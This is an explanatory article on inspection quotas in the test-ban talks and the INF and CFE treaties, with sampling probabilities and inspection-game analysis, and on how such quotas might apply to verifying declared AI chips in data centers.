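# Annual on-site inspection quotas in the INF, CFE and New START treaties, and what such quotas would mean for sampling AI data centers

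## What an inspection quota fixes, and how sampling works

An inspection quota is the negotiated maximum number of on-site inspections that one party to an agreement may make on another's territory in a given period, usually a year. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on one in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles. NATO and Warsaw Pact states adopted another in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990, which capped tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. The United States also agreed on inspection quotas for long-range nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in START I (1991) and with Russia in New START (2010). Since 2023, researchers have proposed inspecting AI data centers along similar lines. No treaty on AI chips exists yet, so estimates of the effect of a yearly limit on visits have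 to rely on the arms control record and some arithmetic.

A quota can be flat, meaning a number of visits, or proportional, meaning a percentage of the units a state has declared. A state's active quota is the number of inspections it may carry out, and its passive quota is the number it must accept. Between two parties, each state's active quota equals the other's passive quota. With many parties this no longer holds, because several inspecting states have to share one country's passive quota. NATO allies divided up their first CFE inspections for this reason, and an account on the Federation of American Scientists website describes a coordinated schedule that kept two allied teams from arriving at the same site.

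### Declare first, then check some of it

Under the stronger US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties, each side reported the number, type and location of its treaty-limited weapons, and the other side checked those reports with satellites and with visits that mostly involved simple measurement (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

Inspections depend heavily on the declaration, which gives inspectors a specific claim about a specific place to check. Otherwise they would have to search a whole country for an unknown number of weapons. The host must explain any mismatch between the declaration and what inspectors find. A state that wants extra missiles must either keep them at a declared base, where inspectors may count more than it declared, or hide them elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011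 report for the US Congress, points out that building hiding places adds to the cost of a violation and may leave the cheater less sure that the hidden weapons are worth having.

Checking every declared site every year would settle most doubts about those sites, but inspectors can rarely do it because they lack time and resources or because the agreement limits them (Avenhaus and Canty 1996, *Attributes Sampling*). They check a random sample instead, so a host who cannot predict the choice has to worry about every site. The Congressional Research Service lists detecting violations, deterring them and building confidence in the treaty as purposes of verification, and concedes that no treaty is "100% verifiable". Avenhaus and Canty consider certifying that a state has behaved legally as important as catching one that has not. A state that complies therefore has its own reason to want inspections.

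### What the negotiators have to settle

A quota regime must set more than the number of visits, and that number can change over a treaty's life. The CFE quota was higher in the first months so that parties could test the accuracy of the initial declarations, according to the article-by-article analysis of the treaty that FAS hosts. These early visits are called baseline inspections.

The parties must also agree which places are open to inspection. Most quotas cover declared sites, whose location and holdings a party has reported. Challenge inspections cover undeclared sites, and states restrict them much more tightly. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, a country requesting an on-site inspection would have to produce evidence and persuade 30 of the 51 members of an executive council, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009).

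In a short-notice inspection, the team names the declared site it will inspect only after arriving in the country. This is the designation, and from then on pre-inspection restrictions forbid the host to move relevant items out. The sampling arithmetic below depends on some such rule, because a host with a week's notice can fill a gap before the inspectors reach the site.

Hosts can limit what inspectors examine after they arrive. At North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site, according to the same journal article, American and international inspectors could visit only three of the many buildings. A less obvious version of the problem arose under the CFE Treaty. FAS's *Declared Site Access* recounts how Lt. Colonel Jan Karcz, on the inspecting side, argued that Russia was interpreting "declared site", and therefore the access it owed, in a way that did not match the negotiating history. A large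 number of visits is worth little if the host decides afterwards what counts as the site.

### Why anyone wants a cap

Cost is one reason, since inspections require trained people, travel and escorts. They also interrupt the site's normal work. The Congressional Research Service found that by the time New START replaced START I, both governments wanted a simpler and cheaper regime that interfered less with military operations.

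The other reason is espionage, because some of what inspectors see has no bearing on the treaty. During the US debate over New START, some critics doubted that the monitoring would reveal enough about Russian forces, while others feared it would show Russia too much about American ones. The same fear was present in the earlier test-ban talks, where the two sides could not agree on a number of inspections. The Limited Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests partly for that reason. A study from SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, written during the Reagan administration, warned that seeking certainty through ever more intrusive checks becomes self-defeating if pushed too far.

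There is no technically correct quota. Strait and Sicherman (2008), in *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation*, tried to work one out for the CFE Treaty. (2008 is the catalogue date; the text predates the treaty.) They found that the number depends on policy choices: what chances of detection and false accusation the alliance will accept, how much intrusion an extra visit is worth, how large a violation must be to matter militarily, and how far allies rely on each other's inspections. Any quota implies answers to these questions, whether or not the negotiators discussed them in those terms.

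The two reasons for a cap are cost and espionage. Cost depends mostly on the number of visits, but the risk of espionage depends at least as much on what inspectors may look at, so a host confident that they will see nothing sensitive can accept more visits.

### The same scheme for AI chips

The AI counterpart would be a declared list of data centers, each with a stated number of accelerator chips, the specialised processors that run AI computations. Inspectors would visit some of the sites, read the serial numbers on some of the chips and compare them with the list.

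In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe an on-site inspection in detail, though for US export controls rather than a treaty. The company sends an inventory with serial numbers and a map of its racks (the cabinets that hold the servers) in advance, and inspectors then physically check a random sample of chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method highly effective but invasive, and costly enough that it should be reserved for high-risk exports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names the same two tasks, counting the chips and matching their unique identifiers. Data center inspections could expose trade secrets, much as treaty inspections could expose military ones, so *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors might look only at randomly chosen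 chips or racks, to see whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring.

Some proposals do not use a quota. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have states accept continuous on-site verification at declared chip clusters.

A sample from a declared list can only test that list. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect most existing chips to enter an agreement through declarations, and they treat hidden facilities as a separate problem that needs separate tools. That second problem is large. They note that the research group Epoch AI has identified facilities housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for big sites. The distinction has also mattered in nuclear inspections, where Baker recounts that an international system designed around declared facilities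 repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The rest of this discussion covers only the declared list.

### Some sampling vocabulary

The population is everything the inspectors want to know about. Suppose a state declares 100 data centers with 10,000 accelerators each, or one million accelerators in all. The sampling fraction is the share of the population that inspectors examine. If they visit ten of the sites in a year, the sampling fraction is 10% of sites.

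Inspectors will avoid reading all 10,000 serial numbers at each site if they can. If they check 500 chips at each of the ten sites, they have drawn a two-stage sample, first of sites and then of chips within each site. They have examined 5,000 chips, or 0.5% of the population. Quoting only the 10% of sites visited would overstate how much they checked, while quoting only the 0.5% would understate what they can detect, because a handful of checks is enough to expose a site where half the chips are missing.

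Real data centers differ enormously in size, so inspectors may first sort them into strata, which are groups of similar sites that they sample separately. The reason, according to the *Safeguards Glossary* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear material stays in civil use, is that a sample taken only from the large units of a mixed population is typical only of the large units.

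### The chance of finding a false declaration

Suppose D of N declared sites have false declarations, and inspectors pick q of the N sites at random, without repeats. They could pick C(N, q) different sets of q sites, and each set is equally likely.

The inspectors find nothing only if all q visits land on truthful sites. There are N − D of those, so C(N−D, q) of the possible sets miss every false site. The chance of missing is the share C(N−D, q)/C(N, q), and the chance of finding at least one false declaration, the detection probability, is

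1 − C(N−D, q)/C(N, q).

With 100 sites, 5 of them false, and 10 visits (all illustrative numbers), the chance of missing every false site can also be calculated one visit at a time. The first visit lands on a truthful site with probability 95/100, the second, if the first did, with probability 94/99, and so on to 86/91 for the tenth. The product is 0.584, so the detection probability is about 42%.

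*Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a table from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), uses a simpler formula, 1 − (1 − v)^n, where v is the share of violations and n is the number of samples. Here it gives 40.1%, which is slightly low because the formula doesn't account for false sites making up a larger share of those remaining after each visit to a truthful one.

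The table gives the exact detection probability for other illustrative cases, always with 100 declared sites.

| Visits | 1 false site | 5 false sites | 20 false sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 90% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 99% |

The formula gives the same chance of detection when the numbers of visits and false sites are swapped, so five visits with twenty false sites do as well as twenty visits with five. Large-scale cheating is therefore easy to catch with few visits, but a single false site is very hard to catch.

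If the list grows to 1,000 sites and the number of false ones grows in proportion, to 50, ten visits still have about a 40% chance of finding at least one false site. But if the cheat needs only the same 5 false sites, the chance falls to about 5%, so a flat quota becomes much less effective as the list grows. For chips, the second case may be the one to worry about, because the number of missing chips that would be dangerous does not grow when a country builds more data centers.

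The IAEA does the reverse, calculating the sample size it needs from the detection probability it wants. Its approximate formula is n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up, where β is the highest acceptable chance of finding none of the false sites. It commonly aims for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, which would take 5, 13 or 37 visits in the example with five false sites among a hundred. Raising the probability from 50% to 90% nearly triples the number of visits.

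Two assumptions matter a lot here. The first favours the inspectors. If a cheat leaves the same false sites in place, inspectors make a new random draw each year, and with ten visits a year the probability of detection rises from 42% in one year to 80% over three. The second favours the cheat. The formula gives the chance of visiting a false site, which the IAEA separates from the chance of recognising it as false once there. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that smugglers used this kind of deception, staging non-working server replicas with serial-number stickers in place of machines already shipped to China. If such staging fooled inspectors at half the false sites they visited (again an illustrative figure), the one-year probability would fall from 42% to 23%, the same as cutting the quota from ten visits to five.

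### Finding a cheat and estimating a total

With ten visits, estimating how many chips are really there is much harder than detecting whether anything on the list is false.

In the example of a million declared chips, if half the chips are gone from each of the five false sites, the true shortfall is 25,000. Inspectors visit ten random sites, count every chip there, and multiply the shortfall they find by ten to cover all hundred sites. In 58% of cases they visit no false site and estimate a shortfall of zero. In 34% they visit one, find 5,000 chips missing, and estimate 50,000, twice the true shortfall. In most of the rest they visit two and estimate 100,000. The estimates average 25,000 over many repetitions, but no single year's inspection can produce that answer. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in such an estimate, is about 33,000 chips, more than the true shortfall.

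This is a decent result for detection, because one confirmed gap of 5,000 chips is enough to open a dispute, whatever the total. Nuclear inspectors detect discrepancies by comparing individual items with the operator's records, and they estimate the total by projecting the differences they find onto a whole stratum. The IAEA calls this estimate the D statistic. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* notes that the agency's plans assume only item-by-item tests, and examines what happens when inspectors also use the D statistic.

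The two aims also call for different choices of site. An inspector looking for cheating should go where intelligence or odd power bills point, and may well have a better than 42% chance of finding it that way. But sites chosen because they look suspicious do not represent the other ninety, so multiplying their shortfall by ten would not give a valid estimate of the total. *Risk-Based Targeting of Environmental Inspections*, a conference paper on a regulator with the same difficulty, splits inspections into a statistical sample, meant mainly to collect data, and a risk-based one. Under a quota of ten, making five visits random and five targeted would leave the random half with a 23% chance of finding any of the five false sites, and with half as many counts from which to estimate the total.

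## From the test-ban talks to the INF Treaty, 1958–2001

For much of the period from 1958 to 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union argued about an annual inspection quota for a proposed treaty banning all nuclear tests, including underground ones. They never agreed on a quota. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and Arthur Dean, who led the US delegation to the disarmament conference in Geneva, admitted that distant instruments alone could not positively identify a nuclear test. Inspectors would therefore have to visit the sites of unexplained tremors to look for evidence, and a quota would let them visit only some of these sites.

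The units in this sample were seismic events. Nobody had declared their locations in advance, so the visits were closer to challenge inspections than to checks on a declared list.

Formal talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, after a conference of technical experts had outlined a control system. According to the US National Academies, the negotiators soon disagreed widely over how the system would run and how inspections would settle the unidentified events. According to the Arms Control Association, the Soviet Union wanted to agree on the treaty before agreeing on verification. The talks collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Russia in May 1960. They resumed under Kennedy in the spring of 1961 and soon stalled over inspections again.

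### How the two sides arrived at their numbers

The Eisenhower administration had told Moscow that a quota must rest on "scientific facts and detection capabilities", and that it would not accept one based on a purely political decision. The statement comes from a US paper in ICAAD's online archive of nuclear documents. Dean later applied this principle by seeking a proportional quota of one inspection for every five unidentified events.

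Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, explained how Washington calculated the number of inspections it wanted. Soviet scientists claimed that their country had no more than 60 unidentified events a year, and inspecting a fifth of them would take 12 visits. American scientists thought there were many more events, so Washington wanted to allow up to 20 visits, adding one for every five events between 60 and 100. As instruments improved, partly through the US research programme Vela, Dean lowered his figure to between eight and ten.

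The Soviet quota was a fixed number that was not based on any calculation. The day after the US elections of November 1962, Deputy Foreign Minister Vasily Kuznetsov read Dean a memorandum from Khrushchev that allowed two or three visits, and even those seemed to depend on a Soviet invitation. Kuznetsov said each country's own instruments were enough to detect and identify any test. When Dean asked for scientific evidence, Kuznetsov answered that providing it would only prolong the discussion. Dean called two or three inspections unacceptable, and Kuznetsov replied that there could then be no agreement.

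Kuznetsov later told the Geneva conference that in New York that autumn Dean had offered three inspections. Dean denied it and had an obvious motive to, though a State Department colleague had sat in on the November meeting. Kennedy wrote in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, but Kennedy was relying on Dean's word.

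Kennedy and Khrushchev each now believed he had already made his concession. Kennedy pointed out that the United States had come down from 12–20 inspections a year and hoped for a matching Soviet move. Khrushchev answered in January 1963 that he thought inspections unnecessary and had offered two or three only for the sake of agreement. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), complained that the Soviet Union had not offered more than three since 1959, while the United States had halved its request.

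| Date | US and British request | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 1962 | 12 to 20 a year | Never above 3, and none from November 1961 |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10 a year | 2 or 3 a year |
| 1 April 1963 | 7 a year | 2 or 3 a year |
| Later in April 1963 | 30 over seven years, by press accounts | 2 or 3 a year |
| After August 1963 | Underground tests left out of the treaty | Offer withdrawn |

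The American numbers had less scientific basis than Dean's ratio suggests. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many visits they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to the documents of the period. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the File*, Foster said that official policy was ten a year, that he had hinted to Kuznetsov that Washington might compromise, and that he himself thought six would be enough. Washington then asked for seven. Although it had started from a ratio, by then it was bargaining over a political number too.

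The last variation was a single quota covering several years. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, an April 1963 newspaper report digitised by Papers Past, cites reliable sources for an offer of a total number of inspections to be spread over seven years. The sources believed the total was 30, or slightly more than four a year. Such a quota helps inspectors by letting them carry visits over from a quiet year to a suspicious one. Washington also instructed its ambassador in Moscow to explain, if the old misunderstanding came up, that the United States had never meant to suggest it would accept two to four inspections a year, according to notes in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*.

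### Where the visits could go

Kennedy and Khrushchev also disagreed about which tremors should qualify for inspection. Khrushchev implied that inspectors should go only to earthquake zones. Kennedy objected that a tremor in a region without earthquakes would be the most suspicious, and wanted the right to inspect one within the annual quota. He conceded that such a tremor might occur next to a sensitive defence installation, and hoped the two sides could make some arrangement for that. Dean had already suggested dividing the Soviet Union into seismic and quiet areas and splitting the visits between them, so that few would fall in the heartland. This was an early proposal for stratified sampling, though Dean seems to have made it to reassure Moscow.

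Fear of spying persisted throughout these negotiations. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against espionage on the way to a site, as long as the inspectors could confirm that they had reached the right place.

The two sides could also agree to fewer inspections in exchange for unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil, which the negotiators called black boxes. The stations would identify some tremors as earthquakes, leaving fewer for inspectors to check. Khrushchev offered three locations. Kennedy replied that all three lay outside the most active earthquake zones, where stations would have reduced the number of suspicious events the most. At this stage Foster worried more about procedure than numbers. He told the Soviet side that agreeing on a quota would be futile if other inspection rules could block the visits.

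To estimate how much the gap between three and seven visits mattered, suppose for illustration that one of the 60 unidentified events in a year is a secret test, and that inspectors choose events at random. The 60 is the Soviet figure that Dean quoted. Three visits would have a 5% chance of reaching the test, seven would have 12%, and twelve would have 20%. If three of the 60 events were tests, the chances of reaching at least one would be 14%, 32% and 49%. Seismologists could have done better than a random draw by sending inspectors to the oddest tremors first. Still, even Washington's earlier figure of 12 left a good chance that a single test would go unvisited.

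The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The negotiators left out underground tests because they could make no further progress on them. According to an administrative history by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, held by the Johnson presidential library, the Soviet Union then withdrew its offer of two or three inspections but continued to advocate a comprehensive ban.

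### Dresher's inspection game

The detection formula in the previous section assumes the false declarations are already in place when the inspectors draw their sample. But a country planning a secret test can wait until the inspectors have used up their visits.

Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the American research institute RAND, modelled this problem while the talks were still going on. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who may examine a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events under a test ban. The other side can tamper with the population to lower the chance of detection.

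The rules are simple. There are n periods, and the inspector has m visits to spread over them. The other side may cheat in one period at most, and it sees every visit as it happens. A visit in the same period as the violation always catches it. The inspector scores +1 for a caught violation, −1 for an undetected one and 0 if the other side never cheats, and the other side scores the opposite. The value of the game is the inspector's average score when both play as well as they can:

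−C(n−1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k things from n. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, derives this as a special case of a more general result and credits Dresher with the original proof. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, score the same game from 0 to 1, and their formula gives the same answer after rescaling.

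With two periods and one visit, the numerator is C(1, 1) = 1 and the denominator is 1 + 2 = 3, so the value is −1/3. The game is small enough to solve directly, and the table gives the inspector's score for each pair of choices in the first period.

| | Other side waits | Other side cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits now | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector saves the visit | 0 | −1 |

The important entry is the −1 in the top left, where the inspector visits and finds nothing. The other side then knows that no visit remains and cheats safely in the second period. If the inspector saves the visit and the other side waits, the other side faces certain inspection in the second period and gives up, so the score is 0.

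Let p be the probability that the inspector visits in the first period. The inspector averages −p against an opponent who waits and p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, against one who cheats at once. The opponent will choose whichever is worse for the inspector, so the inspector does best by making the two averages equal. Then −p = 2p − 1, which gives p = 1/3 and a value of −1/3. Choosing the period by coin toss would be worse, because the opponent would wait and the inspector would average −1/2.

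The opponent's best plan is also to cheat at once one time in three. If both sides play this way, an average of four games in nine have no violation, one has a violation that the inspector catches, and four have a violation that goes undetected.

Longer games can be solved using the solutions to shorter ones. With three periods and one visit, if the inspector saves the visit and the other side waits in the first period, they are left with the two-period game just solved, so −1/3 replaces the 0 in the table. The same algebra gives a 1/4 probability of a first-period visit and a value of −1/2, matching the formula.

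Dresher's formula also allows a rough comparison of the quotas offered in 1963. In the first column below, the year consists of 12 monthly periods. In the second, each of the 60 unidentified events counts as a period. Both set-ups are illustrative.

| Visits a year | 12 periods | 60 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.55 | −0.90 |
| 7 | −0.10 | −0.77 |
| 12 | 0 | −0.61 |

Raising the quota from the Soviet three to the American seven removes most of the cheat's advantage if each inspection covers a month, but rather little if it covers one of 60 events. The second column is probably more realistic, because a team would have examined one tremor and not everything that had happened in the country that month. But it is too pessimistic, because it leaves out whatever seismologists could tell about the tremors beforehand. Nothing in either column shows why negotiators should have settled on any particular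 number.

### Why an inspector keeps visits back

In Dresher's game, an unused visit has value simply because the other side knows about it. Once the last visit is used, the other side can cheat safely. Dean made the same point to Kuznetsov, arguing that a quota of two or three would amount to one usable visit. Washington could never let itself run out, he said, and after the first visit there would be a long debate over whether it could really use the others.

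The optimal plan in the game therefore uses visits more slowly than an even spread would. With three visits for 12 periods, the chance of a visit in the first period is 22% under the optimal plan and 25% under an even spread. With seven visits, the chances are 45% and 58%. An inspector with a single visit for 12 periods should use it in each of the first 11 with probability 1/13 and in the last with probability 2/13. The inspector holds visits back because a violator is penalized when caught. Von Stengel notes that if a caught violation only ends the game, with no further penalty for the violator, every possible set of inspection dates should be equally likely.

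The model understates inspectors' chances in one respect, because they can detect only what happens in the same period as their visit. A real underground test would leave traces that a team could still find a month later.

Early research on inspection games, from roughly 1961 to 1968, concentrated on a nuclear test ban, according to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty, Kilgour and colleagues, 1996). Michael Maschler's 1966 version of the game was the most useful addition for a negotiator. In it, a caught violation is bad for both sides, because the inspector would rather the treaty held. The inspector can also commit publicly to a random schedule, announcing the odds of a visit but not the dates. The other side's best reply is then to obey the treaty for as long as visits remain, and the inspector does better than without the announcement.

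Later authors, including von Stengel, allowed more than one violation. In his version, the rewards for cheating may rise with each success, as when successive thefts of nuclear material together make a bomb. The game ends when the inspector catches a violation. The inspector's best strategy does not depend on how many violations the other side plans or whether some have already succeeded, which is useful because an inspector rarely knows either.

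Ferguson and Melolidakis found a case in which an inspector should not simply save visits for later. A firm has a truckload of toxic waste to dispose of every day for 20 days, and the inspector can watch the river on only one of them. Legal disposal costs the firm half as much as being caught dumping. The inspector should use the visit on the first day with probability one half, because the expected cost of dumping that day then equals the cost of legal disposal. In this game, play continues after the firm is caught, and every load counts the same. Inspectors should save visits when a quota is meant to prevent one disastrous violation, but perhaps not when it is meant to reduce constant small-scale cheating.

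### The INF allowance

The Soviet Union, which had refused seven visits a year in 1963, accepted 20 in 1987. The INF Treaty required both sides to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres within three years. The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987), which prints the text with a short history, dates Soviet agreement in principle to intrusive on-site verification to the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. Politics had changed a great deal by then, and it probably also helped that inspectors would go to places on an agreed list, whereas under a test ban an earthquake could have led them to an unrelated defence plant.

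The quota in Article XI took effect with the treaty on 1 June 1988. It allowed each side 20 visits per calendar year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and ten for the last five, or 185 visits over 13 years. That total assumes 13 full annual allowances, although the treaty took effect partway through a calendar year. The article contains no rule for carrying unused visits into the next year. In Dresher's terms, a side that had made its last visit by October would leave the other uninspected until January.

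Other inspections did not count against the quota. Baseline inspections took place between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect and could cover every declared base and support facility except the factories. Each side could also visit a site to confirm that it had shut down, and each had to watch the destruction of the missiles. This left the quota for short-notice inspections of working sites or sites the host had already closed.

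Article XI also limited where inspections could take place. Neither side could use more than half of its annual quota in any one basing country, the treaty's term for a third country that hosted either side's missiles, launchers or support structures. American missiles were based in four allied countries, West Germany, Britain, Italy and Belgium. West Germany, for example, could receive at most ten Soviet inspections in a year with a quota of 20, and at most seven when the quota fell to 15. The limit did not apply on American or Soviet territory.

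The two equal quotas produced rather different sampling fractions. The treaty's data list has nine American operating bases in Europe, four of them in West Germany. With 20 visits a year, Soviet inspectors could have gone to all nine twice and had two visits left for support facilities. The Soviet list was longer, with more than a dozen SS-20 bases that held six or nine missiles each. Many of the American bases were much larger, and Greenham Common in England alone had 101 missiles. A Soviet team could check more missiles on a single visit than an American team could at several SS-20 bases.

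### From notice to departure

A quota visit followed a fixed timetable, mostly set out in the treaty's inspection protocol.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Notice that a team is coming | At least 16 hours before it lands |
| Designation of the site | 4 to 24 hours after landing |
| Ban on moving missiles and equipment out | Within 1 hour of the designation time |
| Arrival at the site | Within 9 hours of the designation time |
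| Briefing and safety procedures | Up to 1 hour |
| Inspection | Up to 24 hours, plus 8 if the escort agrees |
| Report | Up to 4 hours |

Baseline inspections had a longer window for designation, from four to 48 hours after landing. For quota visits the limit was 24.

The first notice had to give the entry point, the arrival time, the names of the inspectors and aircrew, and the hour at which the team would name the site. It did not have to give the site or any reason for the visit. Dean had expected an argument in Moscow every time Washington wanted to use one of its few inspections, but the INF rules did not allow for one. The host knew at least 20 hours ahead that an inspection was coming but learned the location only when the movement ban was about to begin.

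A team had to land at the entry point nearest the site, and FAS's copy of the protocol lists Moscow and Irkutsk as the entry points for the Soviet Union. The host could therefore also infer from a landing at Irkutsk that the team was interested in the eastern part of the country.

A team could have no more than ten inspectors, at least two of whom had to speak the host's language, and could split into groups of two or more. At any one time, each side could conduct only one quota visit to a working site and one to a former site. After a quota visit, the team had to return to its entry point and leave the country within 24 hours, but a baseline team could go straight on to another site. Each quota visit therefore required a separate trip, so the inspecting side could not save money by combining several.

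At a working site, the escort first told the team how many treaty-limited items were there that day and handed over a diagram showing where they were. The inspectors then checked this information, as well as the data that the two governments updated every six months. They could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a treaty-limited item, but not inside enclosed spaces plainly too small for the smallest relevant missile. They could also patrol the perimeter, post people at the exits and stop departing vehicles.

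The protocol also restricted what inspectors could learn about the weapons. They examined missiles only from the outside. They could bring tape measures, scales and radiation detectors, but the escort took all the photographs, using the inspectors' cameras. Each side kept a copy. When the escort could not explain an object to the inspectors' satisfaction, the question and the photograph went into the report.

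Diagrams attached to the treaty set the site boundaries, so a host could not redraw them when an inspection team arrived. Foster had wanted some protection of this kind in 1963, warning that a quota was useless if other rules could obstruct the visits.

### What the visits confirmed

The figure of 185 is the maximum number of quota visits allowed to each side, but the State Department's history does not give the number actually made. It records that both sides used the baseline inspections of 1988 to check the declared numbers and locations. The United States destroyed its last treaty-limited missiles in late April and early May 1991, and the Soviet Union destroyed its last declared SS-20 on 11 May. Together they destroyed 2,692 missiles, all within the three-year deadline.

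The history mentions no false declaration uncovered by a quota visit. However, a government's summary of its own treaty is unlikely to list every dispute, and the absence of such cases could also mean that the prospect of visits deterred cheating.

About two-thirds of the visits, 125 of 185, fell in the 15-a-year and ten-a-year periods, which began only after the last missiles had been eliminated. Inspectors on those visits were checking that no missiles remained. They did not have to estimate a total or compare it with a permitted number, because a single missile anywhere would have been a violation. A total ban is much easier to verify by sampling than a limit of, say, 500, under which inspectors must decide whether the missiles they see are among the permitted ones.

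After the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, six successor states had sites that American teams could inspect. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine took an active part in carrying out the treaty, while Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, with one site each, did not send inspectors. The United States had to negotiate new entry points, communications links and a settlement of costs before it could inspect all the sites.

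### Watching the factory gates

Portal monitoring did not count toward the quota and had its own paragraph in Article XI. The treaty let each side keep making a longer-range missile even if one of its stages looked like a stage of a banned missile, provided the two stages were not interchangeable. The Soviet Union assembled such a missile at the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, so the United States could keep inspectors permanently at the plant's gates to check that no banned missiles left among the permitted ones. In return, Soviet inspectors could monitor Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for American Pershing missiles.

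A quota limits the number of visits, so it doesn't apply to a permanent post. The rules for quota visits also excluded missile production facilities, and there was a practical reason to do so. A missile based at an operating site is likely to be there on many days of the year, so an occasional random visit has a fair chance of finding it, but a missile leaving a factory may be at the gate for only a few minutes. If a side had used all 20 of its annual visits on one plant, at 24 hours each, it would have watched the gates for about 5% of the year.

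Up to 30 inspectors could serve at each plant. The inspecting side paid for their accommodation and upkeep, whereas the host provided both for teams on quota visits. With the escort's permission, the inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the site, but only for leisure. The right to monitor lasted 13 years, but if, after the second year, neither side had assembled a missile of the relevant kind for 12 months in a row, both lost it until assembly started again.

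### Sites that nobody had declared

Inspectors could use quota visits only at declared bases and support facilities, or at formerly declared sites that had closed. An American team that suspected a hidden store of SS-20s in a forest could not use one of its 20 visits to look there. In 1963, negotiators had failed to agree on seven inspections, which could have gone to almost any place where the ground had shaken. The INF Treaty allowed far more visits, but to a much smaller set of places.

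For everything not on the list, each side relied on its own satellites and other remote sensors, which the treaty calls national technical means. Article XII forbade interfering with them or using concealment to defeat them. It also set a small quota of requests to display missiles. Up to six times a year, until a strategic arms treaty took effect or for three years at most, either side could ask the other to open the roofs of its shelters at a base for longer-range road-mobile missiles and move the missiles into the open. The host had to comply within six hours and leave the missiles on display until 12 hours after the request.

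The INF Treaty allowed intermediate-range missiles only in declared deployment areas, at declared support facilities or in transit between them, and the host had to report each transit within 48 hours of its completion. A satellite photograph of a single missile anywhere else was therefore evidence of a violation unless a transit explained it, even without a count of the other missiles.

The rights to make quota visits and to monitor the factory gates ended at the start of June 2001, 13 years after the INF Treaty took effect. The ban itself had no expiry date, and from then on each side had to verify it with its own satellites and other intelligence.

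## CFE Treaty quotas set as a share of declared units, 1990–2023

A flat quota like the INF Treaty's 20 visits a year could work for two parties with fairly short lists of missile bases. The CFE Treaty, which 22 NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in Paris on 19 November 1990, covered more than 3,000 military units between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. In that area, each alliance could keep at most 20,000 battle tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Twenty visits a year would have been far too many for Luxembourg, which declared two units with such weapons, and very few for the Soviet Union, which declared 910.

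The negotiators therefore set each country's passive quota as a percentage of its declared objects of verification. Most objects were brigades, regiments, air wings or independent battalions, but storage sites, repair units, training establishments and airfields also counted if they held equipment limited by the treaty. A declared site was a place with one or more objects, so a base with three regiments could count as three objects.

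### What to count

According to Koulik and Kokoski's *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (1991), the quota formula was one of the main disputes over verification. NATO wanted to base it on a country's area and the amount of treaty-limited equipment there, while the Warsaw Pact wanted to base it on the number of military units, storage sites and training camps.

Each side preferred the formula that would send more inspectors to the other. Independent estimates put NATO's version at about 800 inspections a year in the East and 350 in the West, although NATO had the longer list of units. NATO officials objected that counting sites would distort the quotas, because some states had many sites with small arsenals and others had few sites with large ones. Soviet officers objected to the number of visits. They estimated that NATO wanted an average of five teams working each day, each able to inspect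 two or three objects. Over 120 days, the teams could inspect 1,200 to 1,800 objects in the Soviet Union, more than it eventually declared.

The Warsaw Pact won the argument over what to count, and the percentages were a compromise closer to the Soviet figures. Oleg Grinevskiy, who led the Soviet delegation, said inspecting 7–8% of the objects would be enough. To meet NATO's concerns, he offered 15% for the first check, 10% during the reductions, 15% for a second check and up to 10% a year after that. The treaty set the four quotas at 20%, 10%, 20% and 15%.

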